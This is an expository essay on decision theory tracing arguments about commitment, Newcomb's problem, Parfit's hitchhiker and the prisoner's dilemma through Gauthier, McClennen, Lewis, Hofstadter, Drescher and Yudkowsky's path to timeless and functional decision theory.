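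Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to ignore this threat. He later held that it is rational to act on a disposition only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit then changed the example so that the man's disposition to ignore threats had already saved his life. Acquiring the disposition has done him more good than harm, so on Gauthier's revised view he should still refuse to hand over the coconut.

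Gauthier could have avoided this result by requiring the disposition to be useful at the time of the act, but Parfit pointed out that Gauthier would then lose his argument for keeping promises. By the time the hitchhiker reaches the city, he has already had all the benefit of being trustworthy. He would be better off if he could lose the disposition just long enough to leave without paying the driver.

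Another of Parfit's examples comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. The robber sees him take it and knows what it does. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them achieves nothing, since the robber already knows he is insane. But the act results from a useful disposition, so Gauthier's view implies that it is rational, which Parfit found hard to believe.

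Both examples have replies. By 1994 Gauthier still defended keeping assurances but no longer defended carrying out failed threats. The two do seem different, because a farmer who returns his neighbour's help is still better off than if he had harvested alone, while someone who carries out a failed threat is usually worse off than if she had never made it. This explains why a person might keep a costly promise but not set off a bomb. It does not answer the example of the man who ignores threats, because his disposition has still done him good on balance.

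One can reply that the robber in Schelling's example responds to the drug, not to what the man does with his manuscripts, whereas the hitchhiker's driver responds to whether the hitchhiker is going to pay. So it could be rational to pay because the ride depended on it, even if many other acts that result from useful dispositions are irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares later argued similarly, since an agent following FDT considers only what depends on the decision itself. But this reply helps less in the island case, where the man's safety did depend on his being someone who would ignore threats. Someone who accepts the reply may have to say that refusing the coconut can be rational.

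Gauthier's early argument started from the standard theory that an act is rational if it is expected to be best for the agent. He argued that, by this standard, it is rational to believe his own theory instead, because believing it would be better for us. The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, since the two conflict, and that if the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies we should believe.

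A similar objection applies to anyone who argues for a new decision theory on the grounds that CDT would advise people to adopt it. Such advice may embarrass defenders of CDT, but it does not show that the new theory is true.

### McClennen's resolute chooser

The philosopher Edward McClennen reached a conclusion close to Gauthier's by thinking about plans. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if she still prefers to carry out each part of her plan when the time comes. Ulysses is not dynamically consistent, because he wants to hear the Sirens sing and then sail on, but their song will make him want to steer towards them. He foresees this and has his crew tie him to the mast. This makes him a *sophisticated* chooser, someone who predicts what they will later want and plans around it. A *resolute* chooser would adopt the plan to sail on and stick to it without being tied.

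McClennen objected that sophisticated choosers have to give something up to bind themselves in advance. Yudkowsky discusses one of McClennen's examples, in which two players, Row and Column, each have two options and Row moves first. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays safe | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

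Column gets one more unit by exploiting, whatever Row has done. Row foresees this and plays safe, so they end up with 2 each, though both would prefer to trust and cooperate, which would give Row 4 and Column 3. McClennen blamed Column for this, because Row would gladly trust a Column who was going to cooperate. A sophisticated Column might give up 0.2 units for a device that forces her to cooperate, and end up with 2.8. If Column is resolute and Row knows it, she gets the full 3.

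In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) applied the idea to political institutions. He argued that people could benefit from treating constitutional rules as real constraints on their choices, but that those who follow the standard theory of rational choice have to settle for second best.

A sophisticated traveller stranded in the desert would be glad to sign an enforceable contract to pay the driver. If the contract cost $50 to draw up, he would lose $1,050 in all, while a resolute traveller whom the driver believed would lose only $1,000. If there was no lawyer to draw up the contract, the sophisticated traveller would foresee that he would refuse to pay once rescued, and could do nothing about it.

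Unlike Ulysses, who expects his preferences to change, the traveller would most like a free ride both before and after the journey. He wants to commit himself only because doing so would influence the driver. A causal theorist can therefore deny that the traveller is inconsistent. A decision to pay can get him a ride if he makes it in the desert but not if he makes it in the city, so it is reasonable for him to treat the two cases differently.

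McClennen's claim was also fairly narrow. According to the publisher's summary of *Connections* (2012), a chapter in his 1990 book, he offered resolute choice as a solution for agents who do not evaluate options in line with standard expected utility theory. Followers of CDT do maximise expected utility, so showing that they should be resolute requires a further argument.

Yudkowsky argued for this using Newcomb's problem. The predictor's record gives no sign that people who resolve in advance to one-box do better than people who decide to one-box on the spot. The same would be true of travellers in Parfit's hitchhiker problem if the driver could predict both sorts equally well, so a traveller who paid extra to decide early would gain nothing. The causal theorist will answer that only the early decision causes the good outcome. Yudkowsky thought that an agent who cares about outcomes should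 not mind which decision caused them.

Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal theorists, including the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce, regard this conflict between earlier and later choices as rational. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that the best theory of choice would tell people to use.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

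Gauthier's farmer and McClennen's resolute chooser both commit themselves in advance, the farmer by making a promise and the chooser by adopting a plan. But an agent who faces a choice she had no chance to plan for can only ask what she *would have* committed herself to. (Christopher Meacham built a theory around this question in 2010.) The difficulty is clearest in a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent sees the million before she chooses.

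Gibbard and Harper described such a case in 1978. The subject opens the closed box, keeps whatever is in it, and then decides whether to take the visible thousand dollars as well. Of a million people who have taken part, 10,000 found a million dollars, and only 100 of those also took the thousand. The other 9,900 explained that if they were the sort of person who would take it, they would not be millionaires.

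Gibbard and Harper thought it obviously irrational to leave the $1,000 behind. A person who already has the million can add $1,000 to it at no cost, so both CDT and EDT recommend taking it. Yet people who leave the $1,000 become millionaires, just as one-boxers do in the original problem. Gibbard and Harper concluded that the "why ain'cha rich?" argument must be flawed, since here it would support an absurd choice.

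Gary Drescher reached the opposite conclusion in *Good and Real* (2006), where he defended leaving the thousand as part of a wider account of choice. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the case to him, though Gibbard and Harper published a version in 1978. In Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 version, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million only if she predicts that the agent would leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full. Followers of CDT and EDT would take both boxes, so they nearly always find the million missing.

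Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this problem is equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker. In both, someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if she predicts that the agent will give up $1,000 after receiving it. The payoffs also match:

| Hitchhiker | Result | Transparent boxes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a ride and pays | −$1,000 | Sees the million, leaves the thousand | $1,000,000 |
| Gets a ride and refuses to pay | $0 | Sees the million, takes both | $1,001,000 |
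| Stays in the desert | −$1,000,000 | Sees no million, takes the thousand | $1,000 |

Each result on the right is $1,001,000 more than the one on the left, and adding the same amount to every outcome cannot change which act is best. With a 99% accurate predictor, an agent who would leave the thousand gets $990,010 on average, and one who would take it gets $11,000. The difference is $979,010, the same as for the hitchhiker.

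Even so, many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the stories' framing explains this. The hitchhiker story makes readers picture death in the desert, while Newcomb's problem makes them picture money left on a table. Refusing to pay the driver also seems morally wrong because it would betray someone who saved the hitchhiker's life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to presentation deserve little trust.

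But the equivalence does not show which intuition to give up. Someone who finds it obvious that the agent should take both boxes could conclude that the hitchhiker has a moral obligation to pay the driver but no self-interested reason to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore give three independent arguments for taking only one box.

One argument is that followers of both older theories would commit to leaving the thousand if they had advance notice, and that if it is rational to make that commitment, it should also be rational to predictably behave as if one had made it.

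They also argue that a rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. A follower of EDT breaks this rule because she one-boxes when she cannot see whether the million is there, but takes both boxes when she can. With a 99% accurate predictor, she would average $990,000 in the original problem but only $11,000 when she can see inside the boxes. Before the predictor made its prediction, she would therefore pay almost $979,000 for a blindfold.

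The third argument is that agents who leave the thousand get more money on average. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is why the other two arguments are persuasive. Their case therefore still depends on the standard that defenders of CDT dispute.

Yudkowsky had already answered the charge of absurdity in 2010. He argued that when Gibbard and Harper call the choice absurd, they are judging it by their existing way of making decisions. If a new theory had to agree with a person's current judgments in every case, she could never have a reason to change her theory.

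Yudkowsky imagined a woman called Abby who always picks the alphabetically first option when she has exactly four to choose from. Offered a 90% chance of $10,000 and three worse gambles, she picks an 8% chance of $100 because "eight" comes first. Any other choice feels absurd to her, but she can still work out that people who choose differently end up richer, and use this to correct herself. Yudkowsky thought that people who find it absurd to leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem should do the same.

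The example shows that a feeling of absurdity can be mistaken. But Abby's rule costs her money even when nobody is predicting her, and any causal theorist would tell her to drop it. By contrast, the agent who sees the million would be richer if she also took the thousand. Gibbard and Harper's story includes 100 people who did this and received $1,001,000 each.

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that such people are rare exceptions. If everyone who found the box empty would have taken the thousand even with a full box, then only about one in 10,000 of the people with that inclination ever saw the million.

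## Can one person's choice count for others who reason the same way?

In Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker problem, somebody tries to predict what the agent will do. But two people's choices can also match without any prediction, because they think alike. The usual case for studying this is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two people choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. According to a magazine column by the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter, *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983), two researchers at the RAND Corporation discovered the dilemma in 1950 and Albert Tucker named it.

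### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their paper with a version in which the agent plays against her psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, so neither choice affects the other. They know that they reason in the same way and weigh the same considerations. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Her twin cooperates | Her twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
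| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of CDT sees that defecting brings her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000. A follower of EDT cooperates, because cooperating would be evidence that her twin will cooperate too. A follower of FDT asks which choice the reasoning she shares with her twin should lead to. She cooperates, because she will get $1,000,000 if that reasoning leads them both to cooperate and only $1,000 if it leads them both to defect.

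EDT already recommends cooperating, so this case alone is no reason to invent a new theory. But it does raise the question of whether CDT is right to have an agent ignore the fact that her twin will do whatever she does, even when she knows it.

### Lewis's argument that the two problems are one

The table above has the same four payoffs as the table for Newcomb's problem, with a cooperating twin in place of a full box. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, described the prisoner's dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, made the stronger claim that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb's problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

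Lewis retold the dilemma with boxes. Each prisoner can take a visible $1,000 or leave it, and if she leaves it, her partner receives a million dollars. Three things are then true of each prisoner:

1. She can take or leave $1,000.
2. She may also get a million, but nothing she does now will affect whether she gets it.
3. She gets the million if and only if her partner leaves his thousand.

The first two are also true in Newcomb's problem. The third differs, because there she gets the million if and only if someone predicts that she will leave the thousand. Lewis removed this difference step by step:

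1. The prediction need not come first. It could come during or after her choice, as long as her choice has no effect on it.
2. Nobody has to make a prediction at all. A machine could pay out the million whenever some process gives a result that *would* justify predicting that she will leave the thousand.
3. One such process is simulation. Build a replica of the agent, put it in a replica of her situation, and see whether it takes its thousand.
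4. Another person in the same situation is a kind of replica, though perhaps a poor one. Her partner is such a person.

A poor replica is good enough. Let *a* be the agent's probability that her partner will choose as she does, given that she takes the thousand, and let *b* be the same probability given that she leaves it. Then:

V(leave) = b × 1,000,000

V(take) = 1,000 + (1 − a) × 1,000,000

Leaving the thousand has the higher V when a + b is more than 1.001, that is, when their average exceeds 0.5005. The predictor in Newcomb's problem had to meet the same threshold. With these payoffs, EDT and CDT therefore disagree even when the two prisoners' choices are only slightly correlated. Below that threshold, both theories recommend taking the thousand.

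Lewis concluded that a prisoner should take the thousand even if she and her partner are certain to choose alike. He gave the same reason as two-boxers do, that her choice cannot affect whether she gets the million. He called the act "ratting" because he considered it rational. Someone who thinks one-boxing is rational can accept his argument that the problems are the same and conclude that similar prisoners should cooperate, since the equivalence shows only that a person should give the same answer to both problems. The equivalence also makes Newcomb's problem harder to dismiss as far-fetched because, as Lewis remarked, prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

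The philosopher John Leslie (1991) thought that Lewis had not accepted the force of his own points. Leslie imagined a universe with two halves, one containing him and the other containing his exact double. If he wants to kill a bird in the other half, he can throw a stone in his own, because his double will throw one too. He called this "quasi-causing" the bird's death and thought it was as good as real causation for getting things done. A causal theorist can answer that the double was going to throw his stone anyway, for the same reasons as Leslie, but Leslie still cannot expect the bird to die if he doesn't throw his own stone.

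### Superrationality

Hofstadter argued for cooperating in a *Scientific American* column of June 1983, which he reprinted in a collection two years later. In that column, Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, considers a group of players who all use reasoning alone, and who all know this about one another. His argument runs as follows:

1. All the players face the same situation.
2. If reasoning determines an answer, it determines the same answer for everyone. Otherwise the answer would be a matter of preference.
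3. So either all the players will cooperate or all of them will defect.
4. Each player does better if all cooperate than if all defect.
5. So reasoning tells each player to cooperate.

Hofstadter called players who reason like this *superrational*. Each must be rational and must also rely on the others to be rational, rely on them to rely on everyone else, and so on.

He knew that the argument sounds like a belief in magic, so he compared it to doing arithmetic. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who both correctly divide 507 by 13 will get 39, though neither influences the other. Suppose the girl has other pupils' answers to the same problem in sealed envelopes. She first gets 49, then finds her mistake and writes 39. Nothing in the envelopes changes, but she now expects to find 39 in them. In the same way, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating changes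 her belief about what the other players' answers are, without changing the answers themselves.

Hofstadter also compared a player who hopes to defect against cooperators with a music lover who must miss one of two concerts. She would like her friend Jane, who has exactly her taste, to go to the other one and report back, but their shared taste means Jane will choose the same concert. A friend with more similar taste would give a more useful report, but is also more likely to choose the same concert.

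A causal theorist can accept the first four steps. Lewis would agree that two rational prisoners will do the same thing, and he thought they would both defect. Causal theorists dispute the last step, which compares only the outcomes in which everyone chooses alike. Hofstadter's analogy with arithmetic does not fully support this step. The girl gets 39 because 507 divided by 13 is 39, and preferring a world in which everyone wrote 49 would not make 49 correct. In the dilemma, however, Hofstadter uses a preference between two uniform outcomes to decide which answer is correct.

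Hofstadter conceded that "choose" is a misleading word here, and he restated his point by saying that if reasoning leads one player to cooperate, it will lead every player to cooperate. This is true, and so is the same statement about defecting. But reasoning can lead to only one of the two answers, so one of these statements supposes something impossible. Hofstadter needed to explain why a player may still compare them.

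Hofstadter's superrational players all use the same rule for choosing, but that rule can lead them to different acts. In one of his examples, an eccentric will give a billion dollars to one of twenty people if that person is the only one to send him a telegram. Nobody wins if they all send one or if none of them does, so Hofstadter has each person roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular face comes up. The chance that exactly one person sends a telegram is then about 38%, which gives each player nearly a 2% chance of the billion.

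In an ordinary two-person prisoner's dilemma, choosing at random does not help. Suppose a player gets $3 if both cooperate, $1 if both defect, $5 if she alone defects and nothing if she alone cooperates. If both players cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p² dollars, which is highest when p is 1.

### Hofstadter's experiment

Hofstadter tried the idea on twenty friends by writing to each of them and proposing a single round of the dilemma with those same payoffs. Each friend's one choice would count against all nineteen others, so each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. He told them to get as much money for themselves as they could and not to consult anyone.

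He expected most of them to cooperate. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15.

Most of the defectors whose reasons he reported argued from dominance. David Policansky compared the game to a choice between two buttons, one of which always pays more. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the decision. He wanted to cooperate but could not justify it, because his choice would not affect anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, known for his work on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. The game reminded the writer Martin Gardner of Newcomb's problem, and he defected with regret.

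The cooperators didn't give Hofstadter's argument either. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Charles Brenner did not want a magazine to print that he had defected, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin.

Scott Buresh came closest to what Hofstadter had in mind. He assumed that everyone went through the same mental process as he did. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he estimated that about a third of the players would cooperate. He calculated that defecting would then earn him about three times as much as cooperating, so he defected. Hofstadter objected that Buresh had used his own mind to predict the others but had stopped too early, because others who made the same calculation would also defect.

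The experiment is weak evidence about superrational players. In his letter, Hofstadter told his friends that they were all about equally bright, but he did not say that everyone would use reasoning alone, and he later wished he had. He learned that most intelligent people do not find his argument for themselves. This matters to anyone who receives such a letter, because the argument applies only if the other players accept it.

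People who are alike in many ways may still reason differently, and with Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating makes sense under EDT only if the players are likely enough to choose alike. Suppose there is one other player, who will make the same choice as the agent with probability *s*, whichever choice she makes. Under EDT, cooperating has an expected value of 3*s* dollars and defecting has an expected value of *s* + 5(1 − *s*) dollars, so cooperating is better only if *s* is more than 5/7, or about 71%. Two of Hofstadter's friends picked at random would have made the same choice only 56% of the time. Lewis's prisoners needed a probability only slightly above 50%, because mutual cooperation paid a million dollars and defecting added only a thousand.

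Even if people usually make the same choice, one person's choice may not count for the others, because they may have different reasons for it. Dennett and Brenner both cooperated, but Dennett was thinking of how he would feel and Brenner of how he would look in print. If Brenner had expected the magazine to leave out the players' names, he might have defected, while Dennett would presumably still have cooperated.

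Hofstadter noticed that similarity can also undermine cooperation. His friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician who favoured defecting, invented a case in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter would refrain, while Wolf would push. Refraining pays more on average only if there is more than a 10% chance that all nineteen others will refrain. If they decide independently, each must be at least about 89% likely to refrain. A player who feels a slight doubt can infer that the others feel it too. This gives her more reason to push, and she can infer that the others also have this reason, until pushing looks like the only sensible act. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and thought that quick reasoners would be especially prone to it.

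### Drescher's choice machines

Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, came to cooperation from the problem of free will. In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) set out to show how people can make genuine choices in a mechanical, and perhaps deterministic, universe. His central definition, quoted in Tom Clark's (2006) review of the same name, is that choosing is a mechanical process of examining what would be the case if one took this or that action, and then selecting an action according to what one prefers. On this view, saying that nobody really chooses because the outcome was already determined is like saying that a motor exerts no force because its turning was already determined.

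Drescher illustrated this in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, with a simulated creature that has fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The program fixes everything the creature will do. The creature still gets the fruit because it works out that it would eat if it went one way and fall if it went the other. It was never going to walk off the cliff, but it had to consider what would happen if it did. A creature that saw no point in choosing because the future was fixed would do worse.

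This partly answers the difficulty in Hofstadter's argument. In a deterministic world, everyone who makes a choice compares several possible results of a calculation that can have only one. If that comparison is legitimate when the creature considers the cliff, it is also legitimate for a player in the prisoner's dilemma, unless there is some further reason against it.

Drescher then argued that an agent can have a choice about things she does not cause. His example assumes a deterministic universe, in which a past state is a *P-state* if the laws of physics lead from it to Drescher's right hand being up a billion years later. If he wants the universe to have been in a P-state a billion years ago, he only has to raise his hand. Doing so neither changes nor causes the past. But if he kept his hand down because the past is unalterable, he would be making the same mistake as the creature that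 sees no point in choosing, since in a deterministic universe his hand's movement is unalterable too. Drescher calls the connection between raising his hand and the P-state a *subjunctive means-end relation*. An agent can use such a relation to get what she wants, although her act does not cause the result.

Newcomb's problem contains the same connection. In Drescher's version, the predictor records the state of the agent's surroundings a few minutes before she chooses, and uses it to simulate what she will do. If she takes only the closed box, then the earlier state was one that leads to that choice, so the simulation would have shown it and the predictor would have put in the million. The link from her act back to the earlier state is subjunctive, and the rest is ordinary causation, from that state through the simulation to the box. Drescher applied the same reasoning to the transparent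 boxes.

He also answered the charge that the predictor rewards irrationality, like an examiner who gives marks only for wrong answers. A student in that exam does not know how it is marked, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem knows exactly how the predictor fills the boxes and can take this into account.

Cooperation doesn't require a predictor. In Drescher's prisoner's dilemma, the players get $99 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $100 and a lone cooperator nothing. Each player can find the correct answer and knows that the other can too. Someone good at addition can predict another competent person's answer to a sum by doing the sum herself. Likewise, a player can reason that if she, as a correct solver of the problem, were to cooperate, the other player would too, and she cooperates for that reason.

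Drescher hoped to base part of ethics on this. An agent's decision to help a stranger may correspond to a different person's decision to help her, even if that person never hears of her choice and even if she has already received the help. This resembles the golden rule, but it rests on the agent's own goals. It requires her choice to be linked to the choices of many ordinary people, yet Drescher admitted that his argument assumed perfectly rational players who knew each other to be rational, and that he knew of no satisfactory treatment of anyone else. That is a serious limitation, given the results of Hofstadter's experiment.

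### Which links should count?

Drescher's relation has to be more than correlation, or an agent who acted on it would also refuse to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. The hand example suggests how the two might differ. The laws of physics don't allow Drescher to raise his hand unless the universe was in a P-state, but they allow a person to smoke with or without the lesion. If she smokes, then the past led to her smoking, but that past may or may not have included a lesion.

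This test works for perfect predictors but not for the usual, imperfect ones. If a predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent can take one box and find it empty. A lesion could correlate with smoking as strongly as such a predictor's forecasts correlate with the agent's choice, so reliability cannot distinguish the two cases. A better answer is that the predictor works out what the agent will decide, while the lesion does not. But to use this answer, an agent must be able to tell which things in the world work out her decision, and how closely.

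A review on the blog Bayesian Investor, *Good and Real* (2009), raised a related objection. The reviewer agreed with Drescher about Newcomb's problem and superrationality, but could not see how a subjunctive relation could be more than a correlation without being causal. The reviewer preferred to say that taking one box causes the money to be there. This gives the same advice as Drescher's account, but it abandons the ordinary view, which Drescher had kept, that causes come before their effects.

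Drescher said that a convincing case would need a theory of what would be true if the agent acted differently, and that he had not given one. He mentioned Lewis's and Pearl's formal accounts of counterfactuals, but doubted that they were necessarily the right ones for making choices. He described his book as sketching a "modified evidentialist" theory.

Neither Drescher nor Hofstadter gave a rule for calculating which other events vary with an agent's choice. Suppose a woman plays the prisoner's dilemma against her sister, who shares most of her habits of thought but is more suspicious of other people. Hofstadter's argument covers only players who reason identically, and Drescher's covers only players who both find the correct answer. She could get a number from Lewis's formula, which needs only her conditional probabilities, but relying on those would also lead her not to smoke in the lesion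 problem. Yudkowsky later proposed a rule as part of TDT, which Drescher criticised in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010).

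## What convinced Yudkowsky that a different theory was needed?

Yudkowsky rejected the standard view years before he published a full argument against it. In May 2003, Hal Finney wrote on the Extropians mailing list, a forum about future technology, that game theorists consider one-boxing irrational even though it pays more. Yudkowsky (2003) replied in *Re: Status of Superrationality* that the act with the higher payoff was the rational one, and that explaining why required "a timeless formulation of decision theory". He already had the rule he later built TDT on, which was to choose as if one's decision controlled the output of the calculation behind it, wherever that calculation takes place. His later arguments therefore explain why he thought one-boxing was right, but may not show how he first reached that view.

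Other people were looking for something similar. On 30 May 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran wrote a blog post about a procedure he had heard from Joshua Von Korff, a physics graduate student at Berkeley. Von Korff wanted to one-box in Newcomb's problem and to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, a combination that neither EDT nor CDT recommends. His idea was to plan all his future decisions now, pick the plan with the highest expected utility given his current beliefs, and stick to it. If the predictor has not yet made a prediction, a plan to one-box will lead it to fill the box. A plan not to smoke will not remove a lesion, so the best plan includes smoking.

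Easwaran found some of the procedure's other results odd. In one case, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The god gives him a gold coin only if he would have given a penny to a beggar. A selfish traveller who has met the beggar gains nothing by giving, but he would have planned to give before he set out, so under Von Korff's procedure he hands over the penny. The *Timeline of decision theory* notes that it is unclear from Easwaran's post when Von Korff had the idea and whether he ever wrote it up.

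### The 2008 post

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained why he wanted a new theory but did not present it. He had started writing it up, but put it aside when he found it was turning into a small book. He knew the usual complaint that one-boxers have plenty of verbal arguments but no mathematical theory that recommends one-boxing without leading to absurd choices elsewhere. He said he had set out to develop such a theory.

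Yudkowsky's basic principle was that "rational agents should WIN". By winning he meant getting whatever one cares about, which may include other people's happiness. He thought many people treat rationality as a set of approved steps to follow even when they predictably lead to a worse result. He proposed instead to find out which agents leave with the most money, develop a theory of what makes them do well, and use that theory to work out what is reasonable.

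Yudkowsky changed the prizes to show what is at stake. Suppose the agent's daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal. The open box contains a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the closed box may contain one with a 95% chance. He expected a parent to wish that taking only the closed box were the reasonable choice, and thought anyone who wished this should revise her idea of what is reasonable. But a two-boxing parent also wants her daughter to live and would take both boxes for that reason, so the higher stakes make the choice more painful but don't show which side is right.

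Yudkowsky's other main argument was about envy. In a 1999 book on CDT, James Joyce imagined two people who face a version of Newcomb's problem. Irene leaves the thousand dollars and becomes a millionaire, while Rachel takes it and does not. Rachel admits she wishes she were the type of person who leaves the money. Joyce held that she can wish this and still think she chose correctly, because she envies the million that was available to Irene rather than Irene's choice. Yudkowsky answered that it makes sense for Rachel to envy someone's genes, but not a choice she could have made herself. Anyone inclined to leave the thousand would have found the million there, whatever her reasons, so he argued that Rachel should leave the thousand too.

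Joyce and Yudkowsky agree on the facts but disagree about whether Rachel should treat her inclination as a fixed fact about herself, like a gene, or as something she determines by choosing. Yudkowsky admitted that the post was not a decisive criticism of CDT, and some philosophers, including Wolfgang Schwarz in *On Functional Decision Theory*, later objected to judging rationality by how well people do.

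### The precommitment test

The 2010 paper has a more careful argument. Nozick had asked one-boxers why they follow dominance in cases like the smoking lesion but not in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky suggested looking at what an agent would bind herself to do beforehand. He imagined that people had gained the ability to make irrevocable resolutions, perhaps to help them stick to diets. The predictor can foresee a resolved person's choice as easily as an undecided person's.

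Before the prediction, a follower of CDT expects that resolving to one-box will cause the predictor to put the million in the box. She would then get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, so she makes the resolution. A follower of CDT who is going to face the smoking lesion problem has no such reason to resolve not to smoke. Her resolution could not affect whether she has the lesion, and she would miss the pleasure of smoking.

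This gives one-boxers an answer to Nozick. The contents of the box depend on what kind of choice the agent is going to make, but the presence of the lesion does not. The test also counts against Gibbard and Harper's claim that the two problems have the same structure. It meets CDT's own standard, because an agent deciding what to resolve considers only causal effects.

However, a two-boxer can accept that the problems differ and still take both boxes, as Simon Burgess did in 2004. He divided Newcomb's problem into a stage before the prediction, when the agent should commit to taking one box, and a stage after it, when she should take both. On this view, the million is a reason to commit before the prediction, and someone who failed to do so no longer has that reason.

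As in the hitchhiker's case, causal theorists can deny that this advice is inconsistent, because only the earlier decision affects what the predictor does. To answer this defence, Yudkowsky invented a case in which followers of EDT could defend themselves the same way.

### Newcomb's Soda

A volunteer in a clinical trial is about to drink one of two sodas. She has an equal chance of getting either and will not know which one she drank. The chocolate soda gives people a strong unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the vanilla soda gives them one for vanilla. After drinking, she must choose chocolate or vanilla ice cream.

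She will receive $1 million if she drank the chocolate soda and nothing if she drank the vanilla soda. She will also receive $1,000 if she *eats* vanilla. Among earlier volunteers, 90% of those who ate chocolate had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

If she follows EDT, then once she has drunk the soda, the ice creams have these values:

V(eat chocolate) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

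V(eat vanilla) = 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000

She therefore eats chocolate, as a sign that the million is coming. But suppose she could commit herself before drinking. A commitment made then is no evidence about which soda she will get, so the values are:

V(commit to chocolate) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000

V(commit to vanilla) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 501,000

She would pay up to $1,000 to bind herself to vanilla. A few minutes later, she would pay up to $799,000 to be released, although nobody has told her anything new about which soda she drank. A follower of CDT prefers vanilla both times, because her choice affects only the extra $1,000.

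The soda case is a cleaner test than the smoking lesion. A person with a lesion may have had it since before she could resolve anything, so even an early resolution might be evidence about whether she has it. With the soda, a person can commit to a choice before the cause exists.

| | Commits beforehand to | Chooses at the time |
|---|---|---|
| CDT in Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes |
| EDT in Newcomb's problem | One box | One box |
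| CDT in Newcomb's Soda | Vanilla | Vanilla |
| EDT in Newcomb's Soda | Vanilla | Chocolate |

An evidential theorist could say that there is no inconsistency in the last row, because choosing vanilla after the soda is worse news than committing to it before. Yudkowsky thought this a poor excuse, since a person who eats vanilla gets the same money no matter when she decided to. He had made the same point about people who take one box. He argued that if the difference in news does not excuse EDT, the difference in effects should not excuse CDT.

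A causal theorist will not accept this comparison. She rejects EDT because she thinks effects matter to a choice and news does not, so she has a reason to treat the two excuses differently. Yudkowsky recognised that he was comparing decisions only by the outcomes agents experience, a standard he had not yet defended. He returned to this standard when he discussed self-modifying agents.

The example also works only if the soda influences how followers of EDT reason. If they always did this calculation and ate chocolate, they would do so after either soda, and the 90% figure would not hold for them. A volunteer who knew this about herself would learn nothing about her soda from her choice, so even EDT would favor vanilla, which pays $1,000 more. Yudkowsky did not think such an influence far-fetched, because people are very good at finding arguments for what they already want.

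### What four friends said

Yudkowsky wrote that many people who had not studied decision theory would want to one-box and also to eat vanilla. He then tried both problems on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. To make the two problems match, he told them that the predictor had been right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. With these figures, the evidential value is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, the same as for chocolate and vanilla respectively.

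One friend took both boxes and ate vanilla, as a follower of CDT would. The other three took one box. Two of them immediately chose vanilla in the second problem, while the third said chocolate, asked for time to reconsider, and changed to vanilla. Two of the three thought their answers were consistent, and the other felt they were somehow inconsistent but kept to them.

These answers are hard to explain if one-boxers are following EDT, since EDT recommends chocolate. Nozick's mixture of the two theories doesn't explain them either. With weight Wc on CDT and We on EDT, an agent will one-box if 799,000 × We is greater than 1,000 × Wc, and she will eat chocolate under the same condition. So unless she changes the weights between the problems, as Nozick allowed, she will either one-box and eat chocolate or two-box and eat vanilla.

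Four people are too few to show how common the pattern is. They were also all friends of Yudkowsky, and he asked them the questions himself, always starting with Newcomb's problem. He acknowledged that the sample was small and claimed only that some people new to these problems answer this way. A year earlier, in the post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), he mentioned informal experiments in internet chat rooms in which most people's answers fitted his theory better than EDT or CDT, but he gave no figures.

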